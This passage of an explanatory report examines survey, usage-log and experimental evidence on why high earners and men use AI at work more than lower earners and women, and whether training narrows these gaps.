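There is less evidence on pay in Britain. YouGov breaks its figures down by industry and age, and the industry figures broadly fit the FT's finding. In IT and telecoms, 66 per cent of workers use AI in their jobs, as do 57 per cent in financial services, compared with an average of 32 per cent. Both industries pay well. The kind of work matters too. Teaching pays less than banking but involves a lot of writing and preparation, and 41 per cent of workers in education use AI.

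YouGov finds much lower AI use than the tracker does. In its survey, 32 per cent of workers use AI in their current job and another 6 per cent used to, so 38 per cent have ever used it in that job, compared with the tracker's 65 per cent for the two countries together. YouGov's figure leaves out people who used AI only in a previous job, but few workers will have changed jobs and given up AI since it became common.

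The two surveys also differ on regular use. According to YouGov, about 11 per cent of British workers use AI daily, and another 14 per cent use it between once and several times a week. If those weekly users average two days out of five, about 17 per cent of workers use AI on a given workday, compared with about a quarter in the tracker. The difference could come from the samples or the questions. Without a British survey that asks about pay, there is no way to tell whether it affects high and lower earners equally.

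King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) offers indirect evidence, from attitudes to AI. In April 2026 the polling company Opinium questioned 2,000 people in the UK, including 1,215 workers, and separately 506 senior decision-makers at businesses with more than ten employees. Among the decision-makers, 49 per cent thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, compared with 21 per cent of workers. But 63 per cent of the decision-makers and 69 per cent of the workers were worried about the economic impact of job losses. Worry was fairly even across the groups in the study, whereas excitement about AI varied with education and employment status. If people who feel positive about AI are more willing to try it, these differences in attitude would contribute to a gap in use, but senior managers are a small and unusual part of the high-earning workforce.

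Of the public as a whole, 48 per cent said they would rather avoid AI-based technologies. Someone with that preference and a job that doesn't require a computer has little reason to use AI at work.

### Evidence from usage logs

Companies that run AI services can study how people use them without relying on users' memory or honesty. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026. Software removed identifying details, separated work from other uses, grouped similar conversations and matched each group to an occupation and task in official US classifications. The researchers then divided the number of US conversations matched to each occupation by the number of people employed in it.

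Financial analysts, market research analysts and software developers were among the occupations most over-represented in the logs relative to their numbers. Home health aides, fast-food workers and cashiers were among the most under-represented. Some use appeared in occupations covering 88 per cent of US employment, but in the median occupation with any use, people used AI for only 21 per cent of the tasks. As in the surveys, light use was widespread and heavy use was concentrated in a few kinds of job.

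Iscenko and colleagues summarise the link with pay as an elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1 per cent change in another. Their estimate is 2.68, so an occupation with 1 per cent higher median pay has about 2.7 per cent more AI conversations per worker. For larger differences in pay, the effect compounds:

use per worker = *k* × (median pay)^2.68

where *k* is a constant. If one occupation pays twice as much as another, its expected use is 2^2.68, or 6.4 times as high. With the rounded elasticity of 2.5 that the paper gives in its summary, the answer is 5.7 times. The margin of error around 2.68 allows anything from about four to eleven times. Individual occupations also vary widely around this average, so the formula is a poor guide to any particular job.

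This gap looks bigger than the FT's, but the logs count conversations and the FT counts people. A pay difference of only about 64 per cent would be enough to produce a ratio of 3.75 in the logs, and the best-paid group in the tracker probably out-earns the rest by more than that. But if twice as many analysts as clerks use AI, and each of those analysts has three times as many conversations, the logs will show a sixfold difference and a survey of users a twofold one. The difference looks smaller in another of the paper's comparisons, where typical annual pay across the occupations is about $62,000 when weighted by employment and about $83,000, a third higher, when weighted by Gemini conversations.

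Unlike surveys, Google's logs do not show what any user earns or does for a living. The software infers an occupation from the conversation, so a receptionist who asks Gemini to analyse a spreadsheet of sales may be counted as a market research analyst. Chatbots are good at the kind of work that well-paid people do, so this method will tend to credit that work to well-paid occupations whoever is asking, which could make the link with pay look stronger than it is. The method also gives everyone in an occupation the same median pay, so it cannot detect a difference between a junior accountant and a partner.

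Other features of the data probably hide some of the link. The logs leave out the AI features in Google's office software and paid use of Gemini through Google's programming interface, which includes use by large companies. Well-paid professionals are likely to use both. The calculation also excludes occupations with no observed use, such as fast-food cooks, and many of these are badly paid.

Finally, one company's product attracts its own mix of users. YouGov found that, among British workers who use AI for their jobs, 58 per cent use Microsoft's Copilot, 48 per cent ChatGPT and only 17 per cent Google's Gemini. If employers buy Copilot mainly for office staff, many high earners may do most of their AI work in a product that Google's data does not cover. A survey includes this use, provided that people remember it and answer truthfully.

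Education explains part of the relationship between pay and use in the logs. When Iscenko and colleagues compared occupations with the same share of graduates, the elasticity fell from 2.68 to 1.86, so twice the pay goes with 3.6 times the use instead of 6.4. Among households, Ford and Ford found that the difference between the richest and poorest income bands fell from 37 percentage points to 21 after they allowed for education, age, remote work and several other characteristics.

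## Why do high earners use AI more?

High earners seem to use AI more mostly because they do different jobs from lower earners. The tracker's first wave showed that AI use differs mainly between occupations. The Financial Times reported that lawyers, accountants and software developers use AI at similar rates whether they are junior or senior, and that all three groups use it much more than people in lower-paid occupations in the same industries. This suggests that a trainee solicitor's AI use is closer to a partner's than to a receptionist's, even if the trainee's salary is closer to the receptionist's.

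An invented example shows that occupation alone can produce the headline. Suppose 70 per cent of professionals and 15 per cent of other workers use AI daily, whatever they earn. If professionals are 80 per cent of high earners and 3 per cent of lower earners, the rates for the two pay groups are:

- high earners: 0.80 × 70 + 0.20 × 15 = 59 per cent
- lower earners: 0.03 × 70 + 0.97 × 15 = 17 per cent

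These figures are close to the FT's, even though highly paid professionals are no more likely to use AI than low-paid ones. The whole difference in AI use is between occupations. If well-paid lawyers used AI more than badly paid lawyers, for example, that would be a gap within an occupation.

The example depends on very few lower earners being professionals. If professionals made up 20 per cent of lower earners instead of 3, the lower earners' rate of AI use would be 26 per cent and the gap would shrink from 42 points to 33. With high earners at 9 per cent of workers, professionals are only a tenth of the workforce in the original example. A group that small could probably include developers, lawyers, accountants and consultants, but not teachers and nurses as well.

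The FT's evidence on juniors and seniors is also weaker than its evidence on pay. If one respondent in a hundred were a lawyer, the tracker would have about 41 lawyers, perhaps 20 junior and 20 senior. The margin of error on the difference between two groups of that size is about 30 percentage points, so the tracker could miss a large gap. It is less likely to miss large gaps in three professions at once.

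A much larger dataset points the same way. Makridis (2026), in *The Organizational Transmission of AI*, used Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 US employees between 2023 and early 2026. He defined frequent users as people who used AI at work daily or a few times a week. Each half of this table groups the same employees differently, using figures for the first quarter of 2026.

| Household income | Frequent users (%) | Occupation | Frequent users (%) |
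|---|---|---|---|
| $180,000 or more | 46 | Computing and mathematics | 57 |
| $120,000–$179,900 | 33 | Business and finance | 44 |
| $90,000–$119,900 | 26 | Science, arts, education and law | 28–35 |
| $48,000–$89,900 | 20 | Office and administrative work | Low 20s |
| Under $48,000 | 19 | Personal care, and transport | Under 15 |

Suppose a quarter of the top income group worked in computing, a quarter in finance and half in the other professions, while half of the bottom group did office work and half worked in personal care or transport. Based on occupation alone, about 41 per cent of the top group and 18 per cent of the bottom group would be frequent users, a gap of 23 points compared with the 27 that Makridis found. These occupational shares are a guess, and household income includes a partner's pay, but the differences in AI use between occupations are large enough to produce most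 of the gap between income groups.

### The tasks in well-paid jobs

The occupations with the highest rates of AI use produce text, code and analysis, which AI tools are good at generating. To measure this link task by task, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked nearly 14,000 US workers for their occupation and showed each worker that occupation's ten most important tasks, from a database sponsored by the Labor Department. The workers marked the tasks they did and the ones AI regularly helped with.

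*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), the researchers' summary published by the St. Louis Fed, gives the highest and lowest rates of use. AI helped 61 per cent of people who read documents for technical information, and a similar share of those who prepare research reports. Nobody reported using it to drive trucks, present menus or collect specimens from patients. By occupation, the share using AI for work ranged from 87 per cent among computer and information research scientists to 5 per cent among animal caretakers. It was near or above 80 per cent among chief executives and personal financial advisers.

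*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that AI use in South Korea also rises with income and is highest in professional, managerial and office jobs. The paper's interpretation, which it does not test separately, is that high earners use AI more because they tend to do the cognitive work for which it is most useful.

Usefulness alone does not explain who uses AI at work. Secretaries work largely with text and records, and researchers who score jobs by how much of the work AI could do usually rate clerical jobs highly. One such score predicted that 61 per cent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants would use AI, but only 17 per cent did. Among receptionists and information clerks, 8 per cent did. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules, compliance requirements and modest technical skills hold clerical workers back. The scores they used explained between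 5 and 53 per cent of the differences in use between occupations, depending on the score.

Special education teachers and people who repair computers and office machines, for example, use AI at roughly twice the predicted rate, with more than 70 per cent using it in each occupation. These workers have some freedom to decide how they do their jobs, and the researchers think this helps them find uses that the scores didn't account for. Well-paid jobs usually offer more of that freedom than clerical ones.

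Microsoft's research also suggests that AI could be useful well beyond the best-paid jobs. *Working with AI* (2025) used real-world usage data to score occupations by how applicable AI was to their work. The correlation between that score and wages was only 0.13, which means that wages account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in the scores. The true link may be somewhat stronger, because a user's occupation is rarely clear from chat logs, and Bick and colleagues found that software therefore tends to file conversations under generic activities such as editing. Even so, pay is linked only weakly to how applicable AI is but strongly to actual use, which suggests that many lower-paid workers have tasks AI could help with but do not use it.

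European data support the idea that freedom at work matters. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. Twelve per cent used generative AI for their jobs. Use was higher in occupations where AI could do more of the work, and the increase was steeper for graduates, people whose jobs involved abstract problems and employees with a say in workplace decisions. High earners are more likely to fall into each of these groups. The pattern did not vary with workplace size or with how routine the work was.

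### Education and skill

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, told the Financial Times that AI tools are less democratising than their promoters say. In his view, using them takes a certain level of education, abstract and quantitative skills, and familiarity with computers and coding. Christopher Pissarides, a Nobel laureate at the London School of Economics, said that a person's IQ mattered little when technology was simple, but "the more intelligent technology we invent, the more your intelligence matters".

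Acemoglu's argument is mainly about who can use AI at all, and it fits agents better than chatbots. Anyone who can write a message can ask a chatbot a question, but connecting an agent to a company's files or checking the code it has written is much harder without technical knowledge. Pissarides's argument also covers how much people gain from AI once they use it, which a survey of use cannot show.

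Across the US and six European countries, graduates are on average 25 percentage points more likely than other workers to use AI in their jobs, according to Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) in *Mind the Gap*. Makridis puts the US difference at 9 to 16 points after adjusting for age, sex, working hours and several other characteristics.

But much of this could come from the jobs that a degree makes possible. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) compared Danish workers within the same occupation and found that neither years of schooling nor high school grades were correlated with using ChatGPT for work. Grades are an imperfect measure of intelligence, but this is the closest to a direct test of Pissarides's claim, and it doesn't support the claim. American workers who do similar tasks also differ in how many of those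 tasks they use AI for, and the St. Louis Fed summary reports that age, education and sex explain little of that difference.

These results suggest that education affects AI use mostly by determining which job a person gets. They don't show that education is unimportant. Nearly all lawyers have similar qualifications, so comparing lawyers reveals little about the effect of schooling.

### Employers and managers

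Companies decide which tools their staff may use, and the employers of high earners may be keener on AI. *Mind the Gap* can help test this explanation because it covers workers, their jobs and their employers together. Bick and colleagues surveyed workers in the US, the UK, Germany, France, Italy, Sweden and the Netherlands, with about 5,000 people per country in mid-2025 and 3,000 in early 2026. In the second round, 43 per cent of American workers and 36 per cent of British workers used generative AI for their jobs.

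The researchers then calculated how much of the variation between individuals they could explain. Age, education and sex accounted for 9 to 14 per cent of it, depending on the country. Adding occupation, industry and firm size raised the figure to between 16 and 19 per cent. Adding whether the employer encouraged AI use raised it to between 42 and 47 per cent.

A figure below 20 per cent is compatible with the FT's claim about occupations. In the invented example, occupation produces the whole gap in AI use between high earners and everyone else. Yet if high earners are 9 per cent of workers, occupation accounts for only about 17 per cent of the variation in use between individuals. The rest, which is unrelated to pay, is variation among professionals, 30 per cent of whom don't use AI daily, and among other workers, 15 per cent of whom do.

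For the same reason, encouragement can predict very well who uses AI without explaining much of the gap in use between high and low earners. It contributes to that gap only to the extent that high earners receive more encouragement, and some signs suggest they do. In the US, 53 per cent of workers at sites with more than 250 employees use AI, compared with 26 per cent at sites with fewer than ten, and large employers tend to pay more. AI use is also higher at firms that tie pay and promotion to performance, apparently because those firms do more to encourage it and supply the tools.

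It is unclear whether encouragement from employers leads workers to use AI more. Firms have more reason to promote AI where it is useful, and enthusiastic users may be more likely to notice that their employer approves. Bick and colleagues control for occupation and industry but describe their evidence as correlational.

Differences in worker and firm characteristics accounted for 55 per cent of the average gap in AI use between the US and the six European countries, mainly through occupation, industry and firm size. The UK was an exception, as its gap with the US would be even wider if it had the American mix of workers and firms.

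Makridis found that employees who said their organisation had communicated a clear plan for AI were about 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently than those who said it had not. Trust in leadership had a much smaller separate link to frequent use, and most other aspects of workplace culture had none once he accounted for the plan. His main estimate does not adjust for occupation, so part of the 27-point gap may exist because technology and finance companies are more likely to have both a plan for AI and staff who have a use for it.

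Even taken at face value, the link between having a clear plan and using AI frequently explains only part of the income gap. If people in the top income group were 30 points more likely than those in the bottom group to report a clear plan, that would account for about 8 points (0.30 × 27) of the 27-point gap in frequent use. Plans could explain the whole gap only if everyone in the top group and no one in the bottom group had one. For comparison, graduates are only about 10 points more likely than non-graduates to report a plan.

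The sources seem to disagree only about rank. Makridis found that by the end of 2025, the percentage of frequent users was in the low 40s among senior leaders and the low 20s among employees who manage nobody. Focaldata's *Workforce AI Tracker* (2026) also found the highest use in senior positions, which seems to conflict with the FT's finding about junior and senior professionals. Both can be true, because employees who manage nobody include drivers and care workers as well as junior lawyers. Promotion can also change a person's occupation, as when a developer becomes a chief executive, and the difference in rank is then counted as a difference between occupations.

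### Paid tools

High earners also use different AI products. In March and April 2026, Epoch AI and Ipsos asked US adults which services they had used in the past week. About 80 per cent of those who had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, lived in households with incomes of at least $100,000. The share was 64 per cent for Microsoft's Copilot, 60 per cent for ChatGPT and 37 per cent for Meta AI.

Half of US adults live in better-off households, but they make up 80% of weekly Claude users, so they are about four times as likely as other adults to use Claude in a given week (80 divided by 20). They are 1.5 times as likely to use ChatGPT, but only about 0.6 times as likely to use Meta AI.

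Claude's figure comes from 201 users, and the margin of error puts the ratio anywhere from three to more than five. The survey found eight times as many ChatGPT users, so Claude adds little to the overall gap. The figures also cover personal use and free accounts, so they show that income affects which product people choose, but they don't show that the price keeps poorer people away.

People with paid AI subscriptions tend to use AI more at work. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports that, among employed people who use AI, 38 per cent of those on free versions use it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58 per cent of those who pay for their own subscription and 76 per cent of those whose employer pays. A better tool may encourage people to use AI for work, but people who already rely on AI at work are also more likely to buy a subscription or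 ask their employer for one.

A standard ChatGPT subscription costs $20 a month in the US. The annual cost of $240 is 0.8 per cent of a $30,000 salary and 0.12 per cent of a $200,000 one. That could put off a low-paid worker who wants to use AI heavily, but the free versions are good enough to try it. Many people also don't use AI tools that cost them nothing. Bick and colleagues found that only 21 per cent of workers used AI when their employers supplied the tools but no training or encouragement, compared with 10 per cent of those who received none of the three.

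### What remains within occupations

People in the same job vary widely in how much they use AI. Only about one in six US occupations has more than 70 per cent of its workers using it, and no single task reaches that share. One reason is that using AI leads people to use it more. The St. Louis Fed summary reports that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, and that those whose jobs give them good reasons to use it are also more likely to use it outside work. The researchers' explanation is that learning to use AI takes effort, but someone who has learned it for one purpose can easily apply it to others.

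The Danish study is the best evidence on whether these differences follow pay. Between November 2023 and January 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 workers in 11 occupations to which ChatGPT was relevant, including accountants, legal professionals, office clerks, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of each worker's earnings in 2022. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so it can hardly have affected those earnings.

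Before they took up ChatGPT, users already earned slightly more than non-users in the same occupation. Because of this selection effect, a later comparison would show users earning more even if AI had not raised their pay. But the link between pay and use was weak. About 40 per cent of the sample had used ChatGPT for work, and a worker who earned twice as much as another was only about 1.5 percentage points more likely to have done so.

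Age hides some of the relationship, because younger workers use ChatGPT more but earn less. Among people of the same age, experience, wealth and sex, ChatGPT use was 5.7 points higher for those who earned twice as much. The gap fell to 3.3 points among colleagues at the same workplace with similar tasks, so part of the link comes from where people work and what they do there.

The differences between occupations were far larger. Use ranged from 65 per cent among marketing professionals to 12 per cent among financial advisers, who handle sensitive information. Employers' restrictions were a common obstacle in such jobs. In the more recent American data, financial advisers are among the heaviest users, so the low Danish figure probably had more to do with rules and timing than with the work itself.

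The Danish study measured whether people had ever used ChatGPT for work, not whether they used it daily, but the bell-curve model applied to the other surveys gives a rough conversion. If 16 per cent of workers in an occupation used AI daily, the Danish estimates imply that 17 to 20 per cent of colleagues who earned twice as much would do so. That gap is at most 4 points, compared with 44 in the FT survey.

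The gap within occupations may have changed since. At the time of the survey, most people had taken up ChatGPT on their own initiative, and many employers were passive or opposed. By March 2026, most employers in these occupations had their own chatbot initiatives (Humlum and Vestergaard 2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*). Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found that such initiatives narrow demographic differences in use. Agents could widen these differences if employers give the most capable and expensive ones to senior staff first. No survey has yet measured the remaining gap directly by comparing daily use across pay levels within the same detailed occupation.

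## Why do women use AI less, and does training help?

Among workers in the same occupation, one of the most consistent differences in AI use is between men and women. In the tracker's first wave, men were significantly more likely than women to use AI in technology, education and retail. The text of the FT article gives no percentages.

The Financial Times gives one figure on gender, that women are 20 per cent less likely than men to use AI. It attributes the figure to Fabien Curto Millet, Google's chief economist, and presents it as outside data consistent with the poll, not as a survey result. Later accounts make this less clear. Bailey, for example, credits the figure to "an FT analysis, citing Google's chief economist".

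### How large is the gender gap?

Curto Millet's figure is similar to the results of *Global Evidence on Gender Gaps and Generative AI* (Otis, Delecourt and colleagues, 2024), which combined existing studies from many countries. An early version covered 16 studies, and women used generative AI less than men in 15 of them, according to Charter. In the other study, which covered technology workers in a few countries, women were slightly more likely than men to use it at work more than once a week.

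The researchers have since extended the work to 76 sources. Ethier (2026), in *Harvard Research*, reports that 47.8 per cent of men and 39.3 per cent of women used generative AI, among about 319,000 people in studies that covered both sexes. Ethier calls this a gap of 22 per cent, measured against the women's rate. Women were 18 per cent less likely than men to use it, which is close to Curto Millet's figure.

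The Census Bureau's June 2025 survey gives a similar ratio. USAFacts puts the rates at 61.7 per cent for men and 52.4 per cent for women, although Bailey rounds the second figure to 53. But these figures are a poor guide to the gap at work. The question covered anyone in the household, so a husband and wife who both answer accurately should give the same reply, which hides any difference between them. Women who live alone also tend to be older than men who do, which would lower the women's rate even if men and women of the same age used AI at the same rate.

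The U.S. Census Bureau's March 2026 survey is more useful because it asked workers about their own use. Among those who had used AI in their job, 71 per cent of men and 67 per cent of women had used it in the previous week, but 30 per cent of men and 17 per cent of women had used it every day. As with pay, the gap is much wider for heavy use.

The gap between men and women in whether they use AI at all may be closing. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found men and women equally likely to say they ever use chatbots. Two years earlier, men were 11 percentage points more likely to say so, according to The Persistent's *The AI Gender Gap Is Narrowing*. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2024 the gap in frequent use for work narrowed from 3.5 to 2.2 points, but the gap in frequent personal use widened from 4.6 to 5.7.

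| Source | What counts as use | Men (%) | Women (%) | Women less likely by (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethier, pooled studies | Varies by study | 48 | 39 | 18 |
| USAFacts, June 2025 | Anyone in the household, in two months | 62 | 52 | 15 |
| *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, 2024 | Frequent use for work | 15 | 13 | 14 |
| U.S. Census Bureau, March 2026 | Every day last week, among people who use AI at work | 30 | 17 | 43 |

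NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2025), a poll of 1,121 US adults, found that equal shares of men and women used AI at work every day, though more women than men did not use it at all. If about 60 per cent of the respondents had jobs, the poll included about 335 working men and as many working women, too few to reliably detect a 5-point difference. The Census figures imply a gap of about 7 points among all workers, assuming that men and women are equally likely to have tried AI at work.

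### Men and women in the same job

The FT's comparison within sectors does not rule out occupation as the cause of the gender gap. A school employs both IT managers and teaching assistants. If IT managers use AI more and are more likely to be men, men in education will use AI more than women even if men and women in the same job use it equally.

Occupation explains only part of the gap between men's and women's use of AI. In the Danish survey of late 2023, women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work. Humlum and Vestergaard found that the difference persisted among colleagues at the same workplace who did similar tasks.

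In Henseke's European data, mostly from early 2024, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely than women to use AI in the fifth of occupations where it could do the most. In the middle three-fifths, men and women responded to AI's usefulness in much the same way. The occupational groups are broad, with accountants and marketing specialists in the same one, so some of the 7.5-point gap may come from men and women doing different jobs within a group. Henseke also suggests that women may have started using AI later, since another study found much smaller differences by late 2025.

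### What might hold women back?

Unequal access to the tools does not fully explain why women use AI less. Otis and colleagues report that a gap remained when men and women had the same chance to try generative AI. eWeek's *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* attributes this result to a study in Kenya.

Lower confidence is a more likely explanation. According to Bailey, 27 per cent of male AI users in the June 2025 Census survey felt prepared to use it at work, compared with 17 per cent of female users. Humlum and Vestergaard gave randomly chosen Danish workers an expert assessment of how much time ChatGPT could save. Global Relay's *ChatGPT use depends on employer restrictions and training, study finds* reports that women responded to the more detailed version and men did not, a difference the researchers attributed to women's lower confidence at the start.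 But PsyPost's *New research reveals staggering gender gap in ChatGPT adoption* reports that telling workers about the time savings did not significantly change their behaviour.

Some people also fear that others will think less of them for using AI. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers judged images with AI recommendations. Those who knew their reliance on AI would be visible followed about 14 per cent fewer recommendations. This fear can explain a gender gap only if women expect harsher judgement than men or mind it more. There is some evidence for this among students. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italians, cites research in which women were more likely to avoid AI for fear of seeming to cheat, and used it much more once their institution allowed it.

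Men also seem more willing to ignore a ban. In Danish workplaces that prohibit chatbots, use is about a third of its usual rate, but 80 per cent of the gender gap remains. On those figures, roughly 20 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women at such workplaces have used a chatbot for work. Some of women's apparent reluctance may therefore be compliance with the rules.

Concerns about accuracy, ethics and jobs are harder to assess. UNLEASH's *Women aren't behind on AI. They're ahead on caution required for innovation* (2026) describes a Canadian experiment in which the gender gap almost vanished when AI was certain to produce net job gains. No employer can guarantee that, but the result suggests that some women hold back because of the risks rather than because they lack skill. In an August 2024 poll for Google of British education staff who did not use AI at work, 38 per cent said AI was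 irrelevant to their job and 27 per cent cited a lack of training. Fewer cited a lack of trust (16 per cent) or ethics (12 per cent).

### Is training the biggest driver of use?

The FT reports that corporate training is the biggest driver of AI use at work. A survey can show that trained workers use AI more, but employers tend to train people whose jobs suit AI, and those people would use it more anyway.

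Training could appear to increase AI use strongly even if it had no effect, because employers may be more likely to train workers whose jobs already suit AI. In a hypothetical workforce, half of workers have such jobs, and 30 per cent of them use AI daily, compared with 5 per cent of the other half. Employers have trained 25 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second, which makes 14 per cent overall, as in the tracker. A survey of this workforce would find that 27 per cent of trained workers and 16 per cent of untrained ones used AI daily, even if training had changed nobody's use.

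Comparing people in the same occupation removes only some of this bias, because managers may send their keenest staff on a course, or enthusiasts may ask to go.

Formal training cannot explain why most of the people who have tried AI at work did so. If 65 per cent of workers have used it in their job and 14 per cent have had formal training, at least 51 per cent have used it without formal training. Training could still greatly affect how often people use it.

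### Google's pilot in the UK

Curto Millet also told the FT that, in Google research from 2025, a training session for UK workers had led to "a tripling of daily usage" among women over 55. The finding came from a pilot that Google and the research company Public First ran with the trade union Community, the small-business network Enterprise Nation and two groups of schools. Google's *AI's potential to tackle the UK's productivity puzzle* reports that the pilot involved 1,700 people.

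According to Google's *AI Works* (2025), participants had two and a half to five hours of training, sometimes spread over several sessions. It covered how generative AI works, how to write prompts and how to check the answers. Public First surveyed participants before the training, straight afterwards and three months later.

Daily use among women over 55 rose from 9 to 29 per cent, "though the sample was small". Among women of all ages, it rose from 18 to 45 per cent. Bailey's claim that one session tripled daily use among UK women therefore overstates the result.

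The pilot had no control group, so we can't know how much use would have grown without the training. Public First's national polls give a rough idea. The share of British workers using generative AI at work rose from 28 to 34 per cent over about the same period, far too little to explain the increase in the pilot. A control group would matter more if the pilot were repeated, because *Unlocking Britain's next era of productivity* (Alessi, 2026) reports that the national figure more than doubled in the following year, to 73 per cent.

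A bigger problem is that most participants did not answer the final survey. In the schools, 506 people answered the first survey and 104 the last, and the reported rate of daily use rose from 19 to 47 per cent. People who had given up on AI had less reason to reply. If the 402 who did not reply used AI daily at the original rate of 19 per cent, the true rate after three months was about 25 per cent, a rise of 6 points instead of 28. The answers are also self-reported, by people who knew that Google had provided the training and that it wanted the training to work.

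The pilot suggests that women's AI use rose at least as much as men's. The share of women using AI weekly rose from 36 to 75 per cent, while the share of all participants using it at least a few times a week rose from 37 to 71 per cent. If those two measures are equivalent, men's use was slightly lower than women's at the end of the pilot.

### Encouragement from employers in Denmark

The Danish evidence comes from a larger and more careful survey. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*) surveyed about 25,000 workers in the same 11 occupations as before. Where employers did not encourage chatbots, 47 per cent of workers had used one for their job and 8 per cent used one daily. Where employers encouraged them, the figures were 83 and 21 per cent.

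The gap between men and women in ever having used a chatbot was 12 points without encouragement and 5 with it. Where firms provided training, the gap was 3.6 points. This fits the first Danish survey, in which women were significantly more likely than men to name lack of training as an obstacle.

Employers did not choose at random whom to encourage, but the researchers compared similar workers in the same occupation, which is fairer than a comparison across the whole workforce. The results held when they allowed for differences in tasks and firms, and when they used colleagues' reports of the employer's policy instead of the worker's own. Firms' recorded features, including age, size and productivity, explained only 1.3 per cent of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so similar firms had made quite different choices. Employers with unusually enthusiastic staff may still have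 been more likely to encourage them.

Much of the narrowing also follows from the higher average rate of use. Assuming equal numbers of men and women, a 12-point gap around an average of 47 per cent means that 53 per cent of men and 41 per cent of women use AI, an odds ratio of 1.6. If the average rose to 83 per cent and the odds ratio stayed the same, the gap would shrink to about 7 points, because rates closer to 100 per cent leave less room for a difference. Only about 2 points of the fall from 12 to 5 would then need another explanation.

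For daily use, however, an odds ratio of 1.6 means that a rise in the average share of workers using AI daily from 8 to 21 per cent would widen the gender gap from about 3 points to 8. Humlum and Vestergaard do find that encouragement alone may widen the gender gap in frequent use, whereas training narrows it at every level of use. Training therefore looks more useful to women than a manager's general encouragement.

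A Canadian report reached the opposite conclusion. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI training alone won't close gender gap in workplace adoption*, the Prosperity Project, which promotes women's advancement in the economy, found that training raised AI use among men but had no measurable effect among women. Courses may differ in what they teach. The British course told teachers that using AI was not cheating, and a course that covers only prompts would not address that worry.

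### Randomised trials

A trial that assigned training at random would avoid most of these problems. The large Microsoft trial in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) randomised access to the company's Copilot assistant, not training. Among workers with access, average use ranged from 6.3 per cent at one firm to 75 per cent at another, so access alone is clearly not enough to produce regular use. Some firms probably trained their staff, but the researchers could not observe how much this contributed.

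The most relevant trial took place at one of Europe's largest banks. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) describes a plan to randomly assign about 10,000 employees to four equal groups, which would receive short training sessions, emails encouraging AI use, both or neither. The researchers, who include staff of the Spanish bank BBVA and of OpenAI, planned to count each person's messages to OpenAI's tools and the days on which they used them. With 5,000 employees trained and 5,000 not, the trial could detect a difference of about 2 or 3 percentage points in the share who use AI.

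The trial was due to end on 31 October 2026, and no results appear to have come out by early December. The results may understate the effect of training, because trained employees can pass on what they learned to colleagues in the other groups. They will cover only bank staff, nearly all of whom do some work that AI can help with.

### Would training for everyone narrow the pay gap in AI use?

The Danish figures allow a rough estimate. The odds of daily use were about three times as high where employers encouraged chatbots (21 per cent against 8). Suppose that training and encouragement together had the same effect on the workers in the tracker, starting from the FT's rates of 60 and 16 per cent. The result depends on whose jobs suit AI and who has had the training already:

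- If everyone benefits equally, daily use rises to 82 per cent among high earners and 37 per cent among lower earners. The gap stays at about 45 points, although the ratio falls from nearly four to just over two.
- If AI is useful in only half of lower earners' jobs, their rate rises to 30 per cent and the gap widens to more than 50 points.
- If high earners have already had the benefit and only lower earners gain, the gap narrows to between 23 and 30 points.

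The second case is probably closest to the truth. Few workers of any kind have had training, so many high earners would gain too. Training also cannot make AI useful for driving a lorry or cleaning a ward. The British pilot offers little evidence on such jobs because its participants were school staff, union members and people in small businesses. Even among the union members, the share who thought AI applied to their role rose only from 56 to 64 per cent after training.

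Training aimed at particular jobs could do more to narrow the gap than giving everyone the same course. Medical secretaries and receptionists are good candidates, since they are modestly paid and use AI far less than their tasks would allow. Most of them are women, so the gender gap would narrow as well. They would also need permission to use AI with confidential records, and time to practise, which a receptionist with a queue at the desk has less of than a lawyer does. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, lists training, protected time for experiments and support from managers as conditions for turning access into real benefits.

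## How can AI widen pay gaps if it helps weaker workers most?

Getting more lower earners to use AI would narrow pay gaps only if they gained from it. Experiments are encouraging, because in most of them AI helped less skilled workers more than skilled ones. John Burn-Murdoch noted in the Financial Times that this seems to conflict with the tracker, in which the best-paid workers use AI most. He thinks both findings are right, because the experiments compare people within one job, while the tracker compares people across the economy.

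### Experiments within a single job

The best-known evidence comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 people who answered customers' questions by online chat for a large American software company. An AI tool based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not.

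Workers with the tool resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth gained 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth saw no significant change in speed and a small fall in quality. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported gains of 14 per cent on average and 34 per cent for novices, and later papers still quote those figures.

The tool probably helped weaker workers most because it passed on the methods of the best workers, who learned little from seeing their own advice again. Staff with two months' experience who used AI performed as well as staff with more than six months' experience who didn't. They also seem to have learned from the tool, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers remained more productive than before even when it broke down.

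Managers chose who got the tool first, which could have biased the results, but a small randomised pilot produced similar results. The researchers also checked whether weak workers had improved only because they were recovering from a bad month, and found little sign of it.

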